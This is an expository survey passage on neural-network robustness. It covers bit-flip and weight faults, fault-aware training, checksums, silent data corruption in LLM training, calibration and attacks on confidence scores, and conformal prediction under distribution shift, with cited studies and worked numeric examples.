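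In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), a formula limits how far damage to one layer can reduce the gap between two logits:

change in gap ≤ ε · A · M₁ · M₂ · … · D

Here ε is the largest change to any weight in the damaged layer, and A is the sum of the signals entering that layer. Each later layer multiplies the error by at most M, the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one of its units. D is the total difference between the last layer's weights for the two classes.

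Suppose each weight in a layer can be wrong by 0.01, the signals entering it add up to 20, two later layers each have M = 3, and D is 2. The gap can then change by up to 0.01 × 20 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 3.6. The toy classifier with logits of 5 for "stop" and 2 for "no entry" has a gap of 3, so the damage could change its answer. The formula describes the worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction. Random errors would partly cancel out.

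### Why resistance to altered images doesn't carry over

Adversarial training searches for harmful images while holding the weights fixed, so the network never trains with a damaged weight. In the earlier linear classifier, changing every input by ε lowers the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while changing every weight by ε lowers it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute inputs. Adversarial training reduces the first sum but does not control the second.

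Adversarial training can also make a classifier rely on fewer weights, because it pushes the weights of weak cues towards zero. If the strong cue's weight then gets stuck at zero, the classifier has no score left in favour of "stop", whereas the ordinary classifier would still have the weak cues' combined score of 0.25.

In deep networks, errors from altered images and from damaged weights pass through the later layers, where smaller weights would dampen both. Theory alone therefore doesn't show whether adversarial training helps or harms a deep network with faulty weights.

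Tsai and colleagues tested this in a related paper, *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), using a four-layer fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. They used 100-step PGD to attack its inputs and weights at the same time. The adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than the ordinary one, and a network trained to withstand weight changes was only slightly more robust to altered images than the ordinary one. Combining adversarial training with a penalty on sensitivity to weight changes worked best, raising a summary measure of accuracy across both kinds of attack by about 24% over adversarial training alone.

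PGD searches for the most damaging change to the weights, and random hardware faults will rarely be as harmful. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated random damage instead. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, then permanently set a growing share of its weights, chosen at random, to zero. This imitates stuck memory cells, a common defect in chips that store weights in experimental kinds of memory. The adversarially trained network began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the difference became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were stuck.

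They also pruned some of the adversarially trained networks by removing the smallest weights and retraining. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of clean accuracy over five runs.

| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% stuck at zero | 80% stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35% | 70.41% ± 31.10 | 11.80% ± 0.39 |
| 20% | 98.35% | 80.89% ± 13.83 | 12.20% ± 1.64 |
| 40% | 98.32% | 93.60% ± 1.36 | 12.81% ± 2.01 |
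| 60% | 98.39% | 89.10% ± 7.02 | 11.42% ± 0.13 |
| 80% | 98.33% | 72.36% ± 16.96 | 12.54% ± 2.11 |

The runs behind the 70.41% average varied widely. For example, four runs at about 84% and one at about 15% would give almost the same average and standard deviation. Evidently, which weights fail matters as much as how many. With only five runs and so much variation, the apparent advantage of moderate pruning could be due to chance, and Dangarikar and Merkel don't claim an advantage.

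Some of the difference between the two networks could also come from longer training. The ordinary network trained for ten passes over the data, while the adversarially trained one had five more, on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Dangarikar and Merkel plotted the ordinary network's accuracy without giving numbers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They suggest that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes to positions that damaged weights easily disturb, but they say their results don't prove this.

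The two studies agree despite using different networks and different kinds of damage, but both networks were tiny and classified only digits. Neither study tested flipped exponent bits, which produce huge values, whereas a stuck weight drops out of the computation. It is reasonable to expect that adversarial training won't protect against faulty weights, but too early to conclude that it harms large networks in general.

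### Training with faults

To protect the weights, Tsai and colleagues added their worst-case formula to the loss, along with a penalty on large weights. They found that running adversarial training directly on the weights didn't work well, because the attack changes the same weights that training is trying to improve. On MNIST, their method roughly doubled a summary measure of accuracy under attacks on the weights. When they rounded the weights to two bits, the protected network lost a third as much accuracy as the ordinary one.

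Adversarial weight perturbation sounds similar but has a different purpose. It first finds a harmful change to the images, then a harmful change to the weights, and updates the network with both in place. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that this helps resistance to attack carry over from training images to new ones. Heinrich and colleagues also trained their bird-sound networks with perturbed weights. Neither result shows that the method protects against faulty memory.

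Stutz and colleagues developed a method for the random flips of low-voltage memory in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) and its extension, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021). Random bit-error training works as follows:

1. Quantise the weights, which means rounding them to integers with a few bits each.
2. Make a copy and flip each of its bits with a small probability.
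3. Compute the loss with the damaged copy.
4. Use that loss to update the undamaged weights.

Flipping one bit in an 8-bit weight changes it by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps, depending on the bit's position, so most errors are modest and a few are very large. Adding ordinary random noise to the weights would therefore not be an adequate substitute for flipping bits.

The method also clips the weights to a narrow range. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by about 1 if the weights cover the range from −1 to 1, but by only about 0.1 if they cover −0.1 to 0.1. Clipping helps if it forces the network to spread each decision over many weights, so that no single one matters much. Shrinking every weight by the same factor would not help, because the useful signal would shrink as well.

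Cavagnero and colleagues injected faults into the signals between layers instead. They made three changes to a ResNet-44, a mid-sized convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. The first change capped the signals. Networks commonly use the ReLU operation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Cavagnero and colleagues used ReLU6, which also reduces any value above 6 to 6. If a fault produces a signal of 10³⁷, the next layer receives only 6.

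The second change was to inject about 3.75 million faults during training. Single bit flips had no visible effect on training, so Cavagnero and colleagues used patterns of corrupted values that earlier researchers had observed when exposing GPUs to particle beams or simulating their circuits. The third change was to apply the cap before normalisation, the step that rescales a layer's signals to a standard range. When normalisation comes first, as it usually does, a few huge values can distort the averages it relies on.

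Together, the three changes reduced the share of wrong answers caused by faults from more than 37.5% to 3.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on a chip without faults. This reduction can't be attributed to fault injection alone. Training took about 70 minutes instead of 50, and the finished network ran as fast as before.

The benefit of training with faults varies with the network. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) measured how many faults two networks could withstand before losing 1% of their accuracy. After training with faults, one withstood over 50% more than before, and MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, withstood three times as many. Faults in the networks' 32-bit parts were large enough to make training unstable, so the experiment assumed that hardware would protect those parts.

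Permanent faults can be handled differently because their locations can be known in advance. A stuck bit halves the number of values a weight can take, but software can choose the nearest value still available. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) combined this with a loss term that steers weights towards the available values. A network with 4-bit weights tolerated up to 20% faulty bits on CIFAR-10, and one with 3-bit weights up to 30%. The method needs a map of the stuck bits, so it does not protect against random flips that occur later.

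Another idea is to look for weights whose exact values matter less. Near the end of training, the loss after a small change Δ to the weights θ is roughly

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) applies this idea to damaged weights. If training halves the curvature, the same small error raises the loss by half as much. But the approximation holds only for small changes, so it gives no assurance about a weight that jumps from 0.5 to 10³⁸.

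### Checks on memory and arithmetic

Error-correcting memory corrects many flipped bits before they reach the network. It stores a few extra bits with each block of data. Each extra bit records whether a certain subset of the data contains an odd or an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the memory identifies it by checking which subsets no longer match their records, then flips it back. The memory may be unable to correct several flips in the same block.

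Error-correcting memory also can't detect a processor's mistakes. If the processor multiplies two correct numbers and gets the wrong answer, the memory stores that answer without reporting an error. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between the number of memory errors their faulty GPUs logged and the silent corruption those GPUs produced. The GPUs' temperatures and clock speeds also looked normal.

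Checksums can catch such mistakes in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs A by its weights W to get Y. Adding up the rows of A and multiplying the total by W must give the same result as adding up the rows of Y. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The correct Y has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), which add up to (14, 30). The rows of A add up to (4, 6), and multiplying that by W also gives (14, 30). If the chip miscalculates either 10 in Y as 11, the totals no longer match.

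This check misses errors in the stored weights. If a memory fault changes the 5 in W to a 7, both calculations use the wrong weight, and both give 42 for the second total. Detecting that error requires a checksum of W computed while the weights were correct. Checksums work best alongside error-correcting memory. *ReaLM* (2025), a checksum system for language models, checks only the arithmetic and assumes that error-correcting memory will protect the stored data.

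A system can also monitor a network for unusual behaviour while it runs. BARE-AI, which Rahaman and colleagues proposed in October 2026, adds counters to the chip that record statistics for each layer, such as how many signals are zero and how large the largest ones are. A small built-in classifier compares these statistics with normal ones. When it detects a problem, BARE-AI finds the layers that have changed most and resets suspicious weights to values typical of their layer.

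Rahaman and colleagues designed BARE-AI mainly for deliberate flips, though they also tested random ones. It detected up to 98% of attacks on image models and 74% to 95% of those on language models. Repair restored image models almost to their original accuracy, but language models only partly. The counters increased energy use by less than 3% and the time per answer by about 10%. Error-correcting memory needs more extra bits to correct more flips, while the counters' overhead doesn't grow with the number of flips. After an alarm, a car could also reload its weights from a clean copy or switch to a safer mode.

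### Silent errors during training

Faults can do more lasting harm during training. Large models train on thousands of chips that combine their gradients at every step, so one wrong gradient can affect every copy of the model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites warnings about this from ByteDance and DeepSeek. A NaN can spread through the cluster and stop it. A wrong number of normal size is harder to notice, because training seems to continue as usual. Meta estimates that the effects of such errors can take weeks or months to appear.

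Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared healthy machines with faulty ones that a cloud provider had removed from service. The faulty machines usually disturbed the gradients only slightly, but training on them could produce different final weights and sometimes made the loss jump suddenly. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that the size of an error is a poor predictor of its harm, since some large errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates. Its protection method kept results close to those of fault-free training when faults were sparse.

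Such faults are common enough to disrupt large projects. Zheng and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs in which a piece of hardware failed every 2.78 hours. Silent corruption in GPUs accounted for about 1.4% of the failures, or about one case every eight days. Google reports a case every one to two weeks in its clusters.

The faults are also easy to mistake for software bugs. ByteDance engineers restarted one training job ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in at least six of the runs, at different steps, and stayed normal in others. A software bug would normally cause a failure at the same step each time, so they suspected the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU.

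Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, because many of these chips failed only on particular operations and values. When engineers repeated the calculation that had exposed each chip, one made errors every time and another about once in a hundred million repetitions. Zheng and colleagues therefore built SDCHunter, which reruns the original training job instead of a general test. It gives two groups of GPUs the same data and runs every operation in a fixed order, so healthy groups must produce identical bits. Comparing short fingerprints of the results adds 3% to the running time and narrows the search to a small group, in which a detailed comparison then finds the faulty chip. The system has dealt with 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to less than an hour.

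### Faults in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so a brief fault can affect everything that follows. Huang and colleagues flipped a single bit at random in models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights and tested them on 13 tasks. They compared flips in stored weights with flips in the results of calculations.

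The table gives average accuracy for three models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Without faults, the models averaged 83.71% on BoolQ and 42.43% on HumanEval.

| When the bit flips | BoolQ, calculation | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, calculation | HumanEval, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the model reads the prompt | 82.81% | 82.05% | 40.18% | 38.23% |
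| At the first token of the answer | 79.47% | 83.12% | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| At a later token | 83.71% | 83.71% | 41.99% | 41.85% |

On BoolQ, the first token determines the answer, so later faults don't affect it. Programs are longer, and a damaged weight keeps affecting them until the end, while a fault in one calculation may not change any token. The average effect is also small because most flips hit unimportant bits. When Huang and colleagues always flipped the top exponent bit in one model, its accuracy on BoolQ fell to 62.79%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%.

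The effect of an error also depends on where in the model it occurs. Errors in the early and middle layers often faded before they reached the output, but those in the last three or four layers had little chance to fade. Operations that compress many signals into fewer were especially fragile. Models built from many specialised parts, called experts, were less affected by damaged weights, because they used only 20% to 30% of their experts at a time and a fault in an unused expert has no effect.

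These patterns make it possible to protect models with less computation. Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to operations that keep or reduce the number of signals, which make up about 31% of the multiplication work. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss, depending on the model and task. They also had one model generate its first token twice and start again if the two differed. This caught 82% of the harmful calculation faults and made users wait only 3.4% longer for the first token. Most of the faults it missed had already corrupted the model's stored record of the prompt, so both attempts could give the same wrong token.

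More flipped bits change the kind of failure as well as its frequency. Wen and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights of models that solved competition mathematics or wrote code, at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. At the lowest rates, most corrupted answers were still fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, the mathematics models began to mix languages or stop too early, and finally produced meaningless strings of tokens. The code models changed more abruptly, and all of their corrupted answers were meaningless above a rate of 10⁻⁹, or about 110 wrong bits in 7 billion 16-bit weights. A simple filter could catch meaningless output, but a fluent answer with one wrong step looks much like a mistake from an uncorrupted model.

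## Confidence estimates and prediction sets

A system can cope with some wrong answers if it can identify doubtful ones. Most systems use softmax confidence for this, but it can be badly misleading. Mishra and colleagues' system, for example, labelled a shop's blue board a "direction" sign with 89% confidence. Adversarial training usually lowers a network's confidence, particularly in its wrong answers. That can make the network safer to use, but often leaves it underconfident, and sometimes its confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are right. Developers who want a guarantee can have the system output a set of possible labels instead of one. Changed data and attacks can break that guarantee, and restoring it makes the sets larger.

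### Noise and lack of knowledge

A road sign may be so worn that its number could be 30 or 80. More training photographs would not help, because the image lacks the information needed to tell them apart. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the task. A rare sign in perfect condition may also lead to an uncertain prediction, but only because the training data contained too few examples of it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as the training data grows.

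A single softmax output cannot separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by limited training data. Suppose two networks, trained separately on the same data, classify a speed-limit sign. If both assign 50% to "30" and 50% to "80", the image is probably ambiguous. If one assigns 90% to "30" and the other assigns it 10%, the average is again 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The variance of the two probabilities for "30" is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

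Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, describe variance of this kind as a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, the usual measure is the entropy of the softmax shares:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one label has 100% and highest when all labels have equal shares. The toy classifier's shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% have an entropy of 0.27, and three equal shares would have 1.10. Most research on attacks and confidence uses entropy or the largest softmax share, because nearly all published robust models are single networks with no variance to measure.

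### Measuring calibration

To find out how far a classifier is from being calibrated, researchers sort its answers into buckets by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bucket with the accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n in each bucket b out of N in total:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but both gaps add to the ECE because it ignores their direction.

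A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. If 90% of all signs are stop signs, a classifier that always answers "stop" with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn about this weakness in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. That score is best only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones for each input.

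### Repairing confidence scores

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before softmax. After training, developers use held-out labelled images to choose the T that makes the correct labels as likely as possible under the model. With T = 2, the toy logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "stop" falls from 93.6% to 73.6%. The predicted class doesn't change, because the logits stay in the same order.

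A deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights, so its confidence falls where the networks disagree. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar effect with one network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal signals at each training step. The Monte Carlo version leaves dropout on after training, runs the network many times on the same image and averages the results. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation per prediction, while the other two methods multiply the computation by the number of networks or runs.

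Ovadia and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images corrupted in 16 ways, each at five strengths. The table gives the ECE in percentage points. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the 80 corrupted test sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
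| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and under mild corruption, but its error grew quickly as corruption got heavier, since a value of T chosen on clean images is too small for images on which accuracy has collapsed. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original, so the advantage doesn't come from size alone. The ranking was different for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled part of its input, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 points, while an ensemble had 10.0 and dropout had 8.5.

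The networks in that comparison were overconfident to begin with, but many newer ones are not. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that a ConvNeXt with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet was underconfident, with an ECE of 9.4 points. An older vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced these figures to 1.6 and 2.1.

Corruption generally raises confidence relative to accuracy. It therefore made the older networks more overconfident, but moved the newer ones, which were underconfident, closer to calibration. Temperature scaling interfered with this improvement, probably because it had already removed the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of corruption. For EVA, one of the newer networks, the ECE was 1.8 points higher with scaling than without it at the second-heaviest level of corruption, and 3.4 points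 higher at the heaviest. A developer who expects severe conditions might therefore do better not to apply temperature scaling to an underconfident network.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration under natural shifts, such as new hospital scanners, new places and different animal populations. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. When choosing the temperature, they added texture images unrelated to the task, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. This improved single models' calibration under shift in every task, and plain temperature scaling with the extra images did at least as well as methods designed for shift. However, adding the images often worsened calibration on familiar images.

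Ensembles again improved calibration under shift, but they worked best with a different method, which scaled each network separately before averaging and left out the texture pictures. Scaling after averaging gave better calibration on familiar images but worse calibration on shifted ones, perhaps because a temperature fitted to familiar images partly reverses the drop in confidence that comes from averaging networks that disagree. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models such as CLIP were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, both singly and in ensembles, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks gave the best results overall.

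Roschewitz and colleagues found that combining two changes to training also helped, more reliably than either change alone. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct label with a slightly lower one, and entropy regularisation rewards less concentrated outputs. On two of the datasets, the combination halved the ECE under shift compared with ordinary training, without any later scaling.

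### Confidence after adversarial training

Networks tend to be poorly calibrated on images that are easy to attack. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted test images into ten equal groups by how small a change could alter an ordinary network's answer. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network was most overconfident about the images that were easiest to attack, and its ECE was close to zero on those that were hardest to attack. The trend was the same on ImageNet, except that the network was fairly well calibrated on the most vulnerable group. Qin and colleagues then trained networks with softer labels for vulnerable images, which improved calibration, particularly on shifted data.

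Adversarial training directly reduces vulnerability to adversarial inputs, and it also lowers confidence. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same designs. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, measured as average confidence in wrong answers, even on clean images. Some of the robust models used extra training data and the ordinary networks did not, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

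On clean images, lower confidence did not always mean better calibration. It did not make errors easier to spot either, since the confidence of robust and ordinary CIFAR models separated right from wrong answers about equally well. Under PGD, ordinary networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, while confidence could still be used to detect many of the robust networks' errors. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, confidence was nearly as useful for detecting errors in ordinary networks as in robust ones. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the robust networks had adapted to the kind of attack used in their training.

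Ledda and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the lower confidence. Take a task with two labels, A and B, and an image that has label A with probability z. Ordinary training reaches its lowest average loss when the network's share for A, called α, equals z. Now suppose that an attack can reduce the share of the correct label by β. The average loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

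and setting its derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74. An attack then leaves the correct label with a share of 0.54 if it is A and 0.06 if it is B, the same nine-to-one ratio as the label probabilities. The best confidence stays at 0.5 for an image with z = 0.5 and falls to 0.8 for one that is certainly A, so any shift is towards an even split.

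Whether 74% is sensible caution depends on how the system uses the number. If the car acts only on signs read with at least 80% confidence, this sign goes to a slower check, which is worthwhile if someone may be tampering with signs. If nobody is, the classifier is right 90% of the time but reports 74% confidence, so it is miscalibrated by 16 points and the system wastes effort checking correct answers. Underconfidence may also offset some of the overconfidence that fog or noise causes, as it did in the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested. This may partly explain why light adversarial training improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in Kireev and colleagues' experiments.

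Temperature scaling can correct underconfidence that affects all images alike. But β can differ between images, which may change how they rank by confidence. Suppose one image has z = 0.95 and β = 0.3, and another has z = 0.85 and β = 0.1. Their confidences become 0.68 and 0.78, so the answer more likely to be correct has the lower confidence. Dividing the logits by one temperature cannot restore the order, so this is worse than a uniform error for a system that rejects its least confident answers.

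*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested many adversarial training methods with the same network designs, data augmentation and attacks. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong. A network can therefore become harder to fool while more of its remaining mistakes pass a given confidence threshold.

Their remedy, evidential adversarial training, has the network output an amount of evidence for each class and adds 1 to each amount. A class's share is its value divided by the total. Values of (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give the first class a share of 80%, but the larger total indicates a more certain estimate. During training, the attack searches for the image change that most distorts these values, and the loss penalises the distortion. If no value changes by more than about 10%, no class's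 share can change by more than about 22%. On CIFAR-10, the method gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods, averaged over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack.

### Attacks on the confidence score

An attacker can do damage by manipulating a model's uncertainty estimates without changing its predictions. Making the model look more certain about a doubtful case can get that case past a human reviewer. The attacker can also overload reviewers by raising the uncertainty of ordinary cases. In an example by Ledda and colleagues, a hospital system orders unnecessary tests because altered patient data makes every diagnosis look doubtful.

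Both attacks can use PGD with a new target. The attacker lowers uncertainty by pushing the leading label's share towards 100%, or raises uncertainty by pushing all shares towards equality. Neither attack requires knowing the correct label, but an attacker who knows it can cause more harm by raising confidence in wrong answers and lowering confidence in right ones. In the example with α = 0.74 and β = 0.2, the classifier would answer A with 54% confidence when A is right and with 94% when A is wrong. Its accuracy would still be 90%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

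Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker can raise and lower the entropy of a model's prediction on each image, and called the gap between the two extremes the uncertainty span. The displayed definition in their paper swaps argmax and argmin between the two attacks, but the text describes the attacks correctly. They attacked 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models from RobustBench, all adversarially trained. The attacks used 150 steps of PGD and the usual ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

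The table gives results for seven of the 23 models. The last two columns show the calibration gap in percentage points, with a plus sign for underconfidence and a minus sign for overconfidence.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Mean uncertainty span | Gap without attack | Gap after attack that lowers uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 52.48% | 0.335 | +39 | +29 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 0.368 | +27 | +19 |
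| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 49.25% | 0.821 | +9 | −6 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 63.89% | 0.920 | +15 | +4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.48% | 1.348 | +16 | +2 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 56.16% | 1.934 | +19 | +1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 29.22% | 2.272 | +6 | −20 |

These are the smallest and largest reliable spans on each dataset, with a few in between. One CIFAR-10 model scored only 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues mark that result as unreliable because the model's design hides gradients from PGD. Spans are not directly comparable between the two datasets, because the maximum entropy (in natural logarithms) is 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand.

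Without an attack, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident, as the theory predicts. After the attack that lowers uncertainty, nine were overconfident. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to have smaller spans, but the link was weak. The ResNet-18 had the smallest reliable span on CIFAR-10 even though its robust accuracy was among the lowest. It classified about 86% of clean images correctly with an average confidence of roughly 47%, so it was severely miscalibrated despite its stable uncertainty.

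None of the 23 models had ordinary training, so the results do not measure how much adversarial training narrowed the span. The theoretical argument is also limited to two classes. With two classes, entropy is highest exactly where the label changes, so a network that resists label changes also resists the largest increases in uncertainty. With three classes, an attacker could turn class probabilities of 94%, 5% and 1% into 40%, 30% and 30% without changing the label.

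Other experiments disagree about how well adversarial training protects confidence. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that ordinary attacks on CLIP lowered its entropy on most of 16 datasets, so the model became more certain as it became less accurate. An adversarial training method that also controls the amount of evidence reduced the problem. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), however, reports that attacks aimed at entropy exposed weak calibration in an adversarially trained model, which did worse than its resistance to standard attacks would suggest.

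Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights, are also vulnerable to attack. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), small changes to images strongly shifted the uncertainty of a Bayesian digit classifier, though the network was tiny, with two hidden layers of ten units each.

A model's developer can also manipulate its confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that any network can be copied so that only its confidence on a chosen region of inputs changes. A lender could use this to artificially lower its model's confidence on certain applicants and then reject them for that reason. Adversarial training does not defend against this, because nobody alters the input.

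### Robustness that comes from miscalibration

Extreme confidence can make a model look robust by preventing attacks from finding its weaknesses. Croce and Hein earlier found this in image classifiers, where very large logits leave PGD without a gradient to follow. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same problem in text classifiers, even with attacks that use no gradients. These attacks replace one word at a time and check whether the model's confidence drops. If confidence stays near 100% whatever the word, the attack cannot identify which replacements help.

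Raina and colleagues' main example is a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, with 88.96% clean accuracy. TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words, reduced its accuracy to 17.82%. They then made the model extremely overconfident by dividing its logits by a very small temperature. This changed none of its answers, but accuracy under the same attack rose to 54.35%. When they ran the attack on a recalibrated copy and tried the resulting texts on the overconfident model, accuracy fell back to 17.82%.

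Some adversarial training methods cause this by accident. One version of PGD training rescaled the gradients, which made the model extremely overconfident. The model scored 58.02% under TextFooler, compared with 19.92% for PGD training without the rescaling. After recalibration it scored only 17.73%, so its apparent advantage had come entirely from overconfidence.

Extreme underconfidence can also hinder an attack, and ordinary recalibration may not remove this effect. Under an attack that misspells words, dividing the logits by a very large temperature raised the film-review model's accuracy from 20.11% to 32.18%. Recalibration barely changed the accuracy, but searching for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered it to 21.98%. Raina and colleagues recommend trying other temperatures in every robustness test.

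Changing the temperature during training had a more lasting effect. At a training temperature of 200, a low loss requires much larger gaps between the model's logits. Accuracy under TextFooler, measured after recalibration, rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. This modest gain doesn't depend on misleading the attack's search.

### Sets of possible labels

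Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. It outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The most common form, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier:

1. Set aside 99 labelled signs that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the softmax share of its correct label, so that a high score means a poor prediction.
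3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new sign, compute the same score for every possible label and list all labels that score at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a share of at least 15%. A clear stop sign with shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% gets a set with one label. A blurred sign with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% gets all three.

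If the new sign comes from the same source as the 99 calibration signs, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. In general, with n calibration scores and an allowed error of a, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

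This argument doesn't require the classifier to be accurate or calibrated, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. However, the 90% is an average over all signs, so the sets could contain the correct label for 94% of common signs but only 54% of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the total.

### When the data changes

Conformal prediction can fail under shift because new scores no longer rank evenly among the old ones. Suppose 10% of a city's signs appear in fog. The calibration set has 90 clear signs and 9 foggy ones, and every foggy sign scores higher than every clear one. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, which is the highest clear one. The prediction sets then contain the correct label for nearly every clear sign and almost no foggy ones, so coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct label) is about 90% in the city. On a mountain road where half the signs are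 in fog, coverage falls to about 50%.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift by weighting each calibration score by the image's probability on the new road divided by its probability in the calibration data. A foggy sign gets a weight of 50% / 10% = 5, and a clear one gets 50% / 90% = 0.56. The 90 clear signs then have a total weight of 50, and the 9 foggy ones have 45. If the new sign is also foggy, its own weight of 5 brings the total to 100. The method adds up the weights in order of score, starting from the lowest, until they reach 90% of the total, which happens at the eighth foggy score.

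The threshold has moved from the 90th smallest score to the 98th. The sets now include the correct label for almost every clear sign and for eight out of ten foggy ones, which restores the average of 90%. But the sets also become larger for all signs, including clear ones that did not need a higher threshold.

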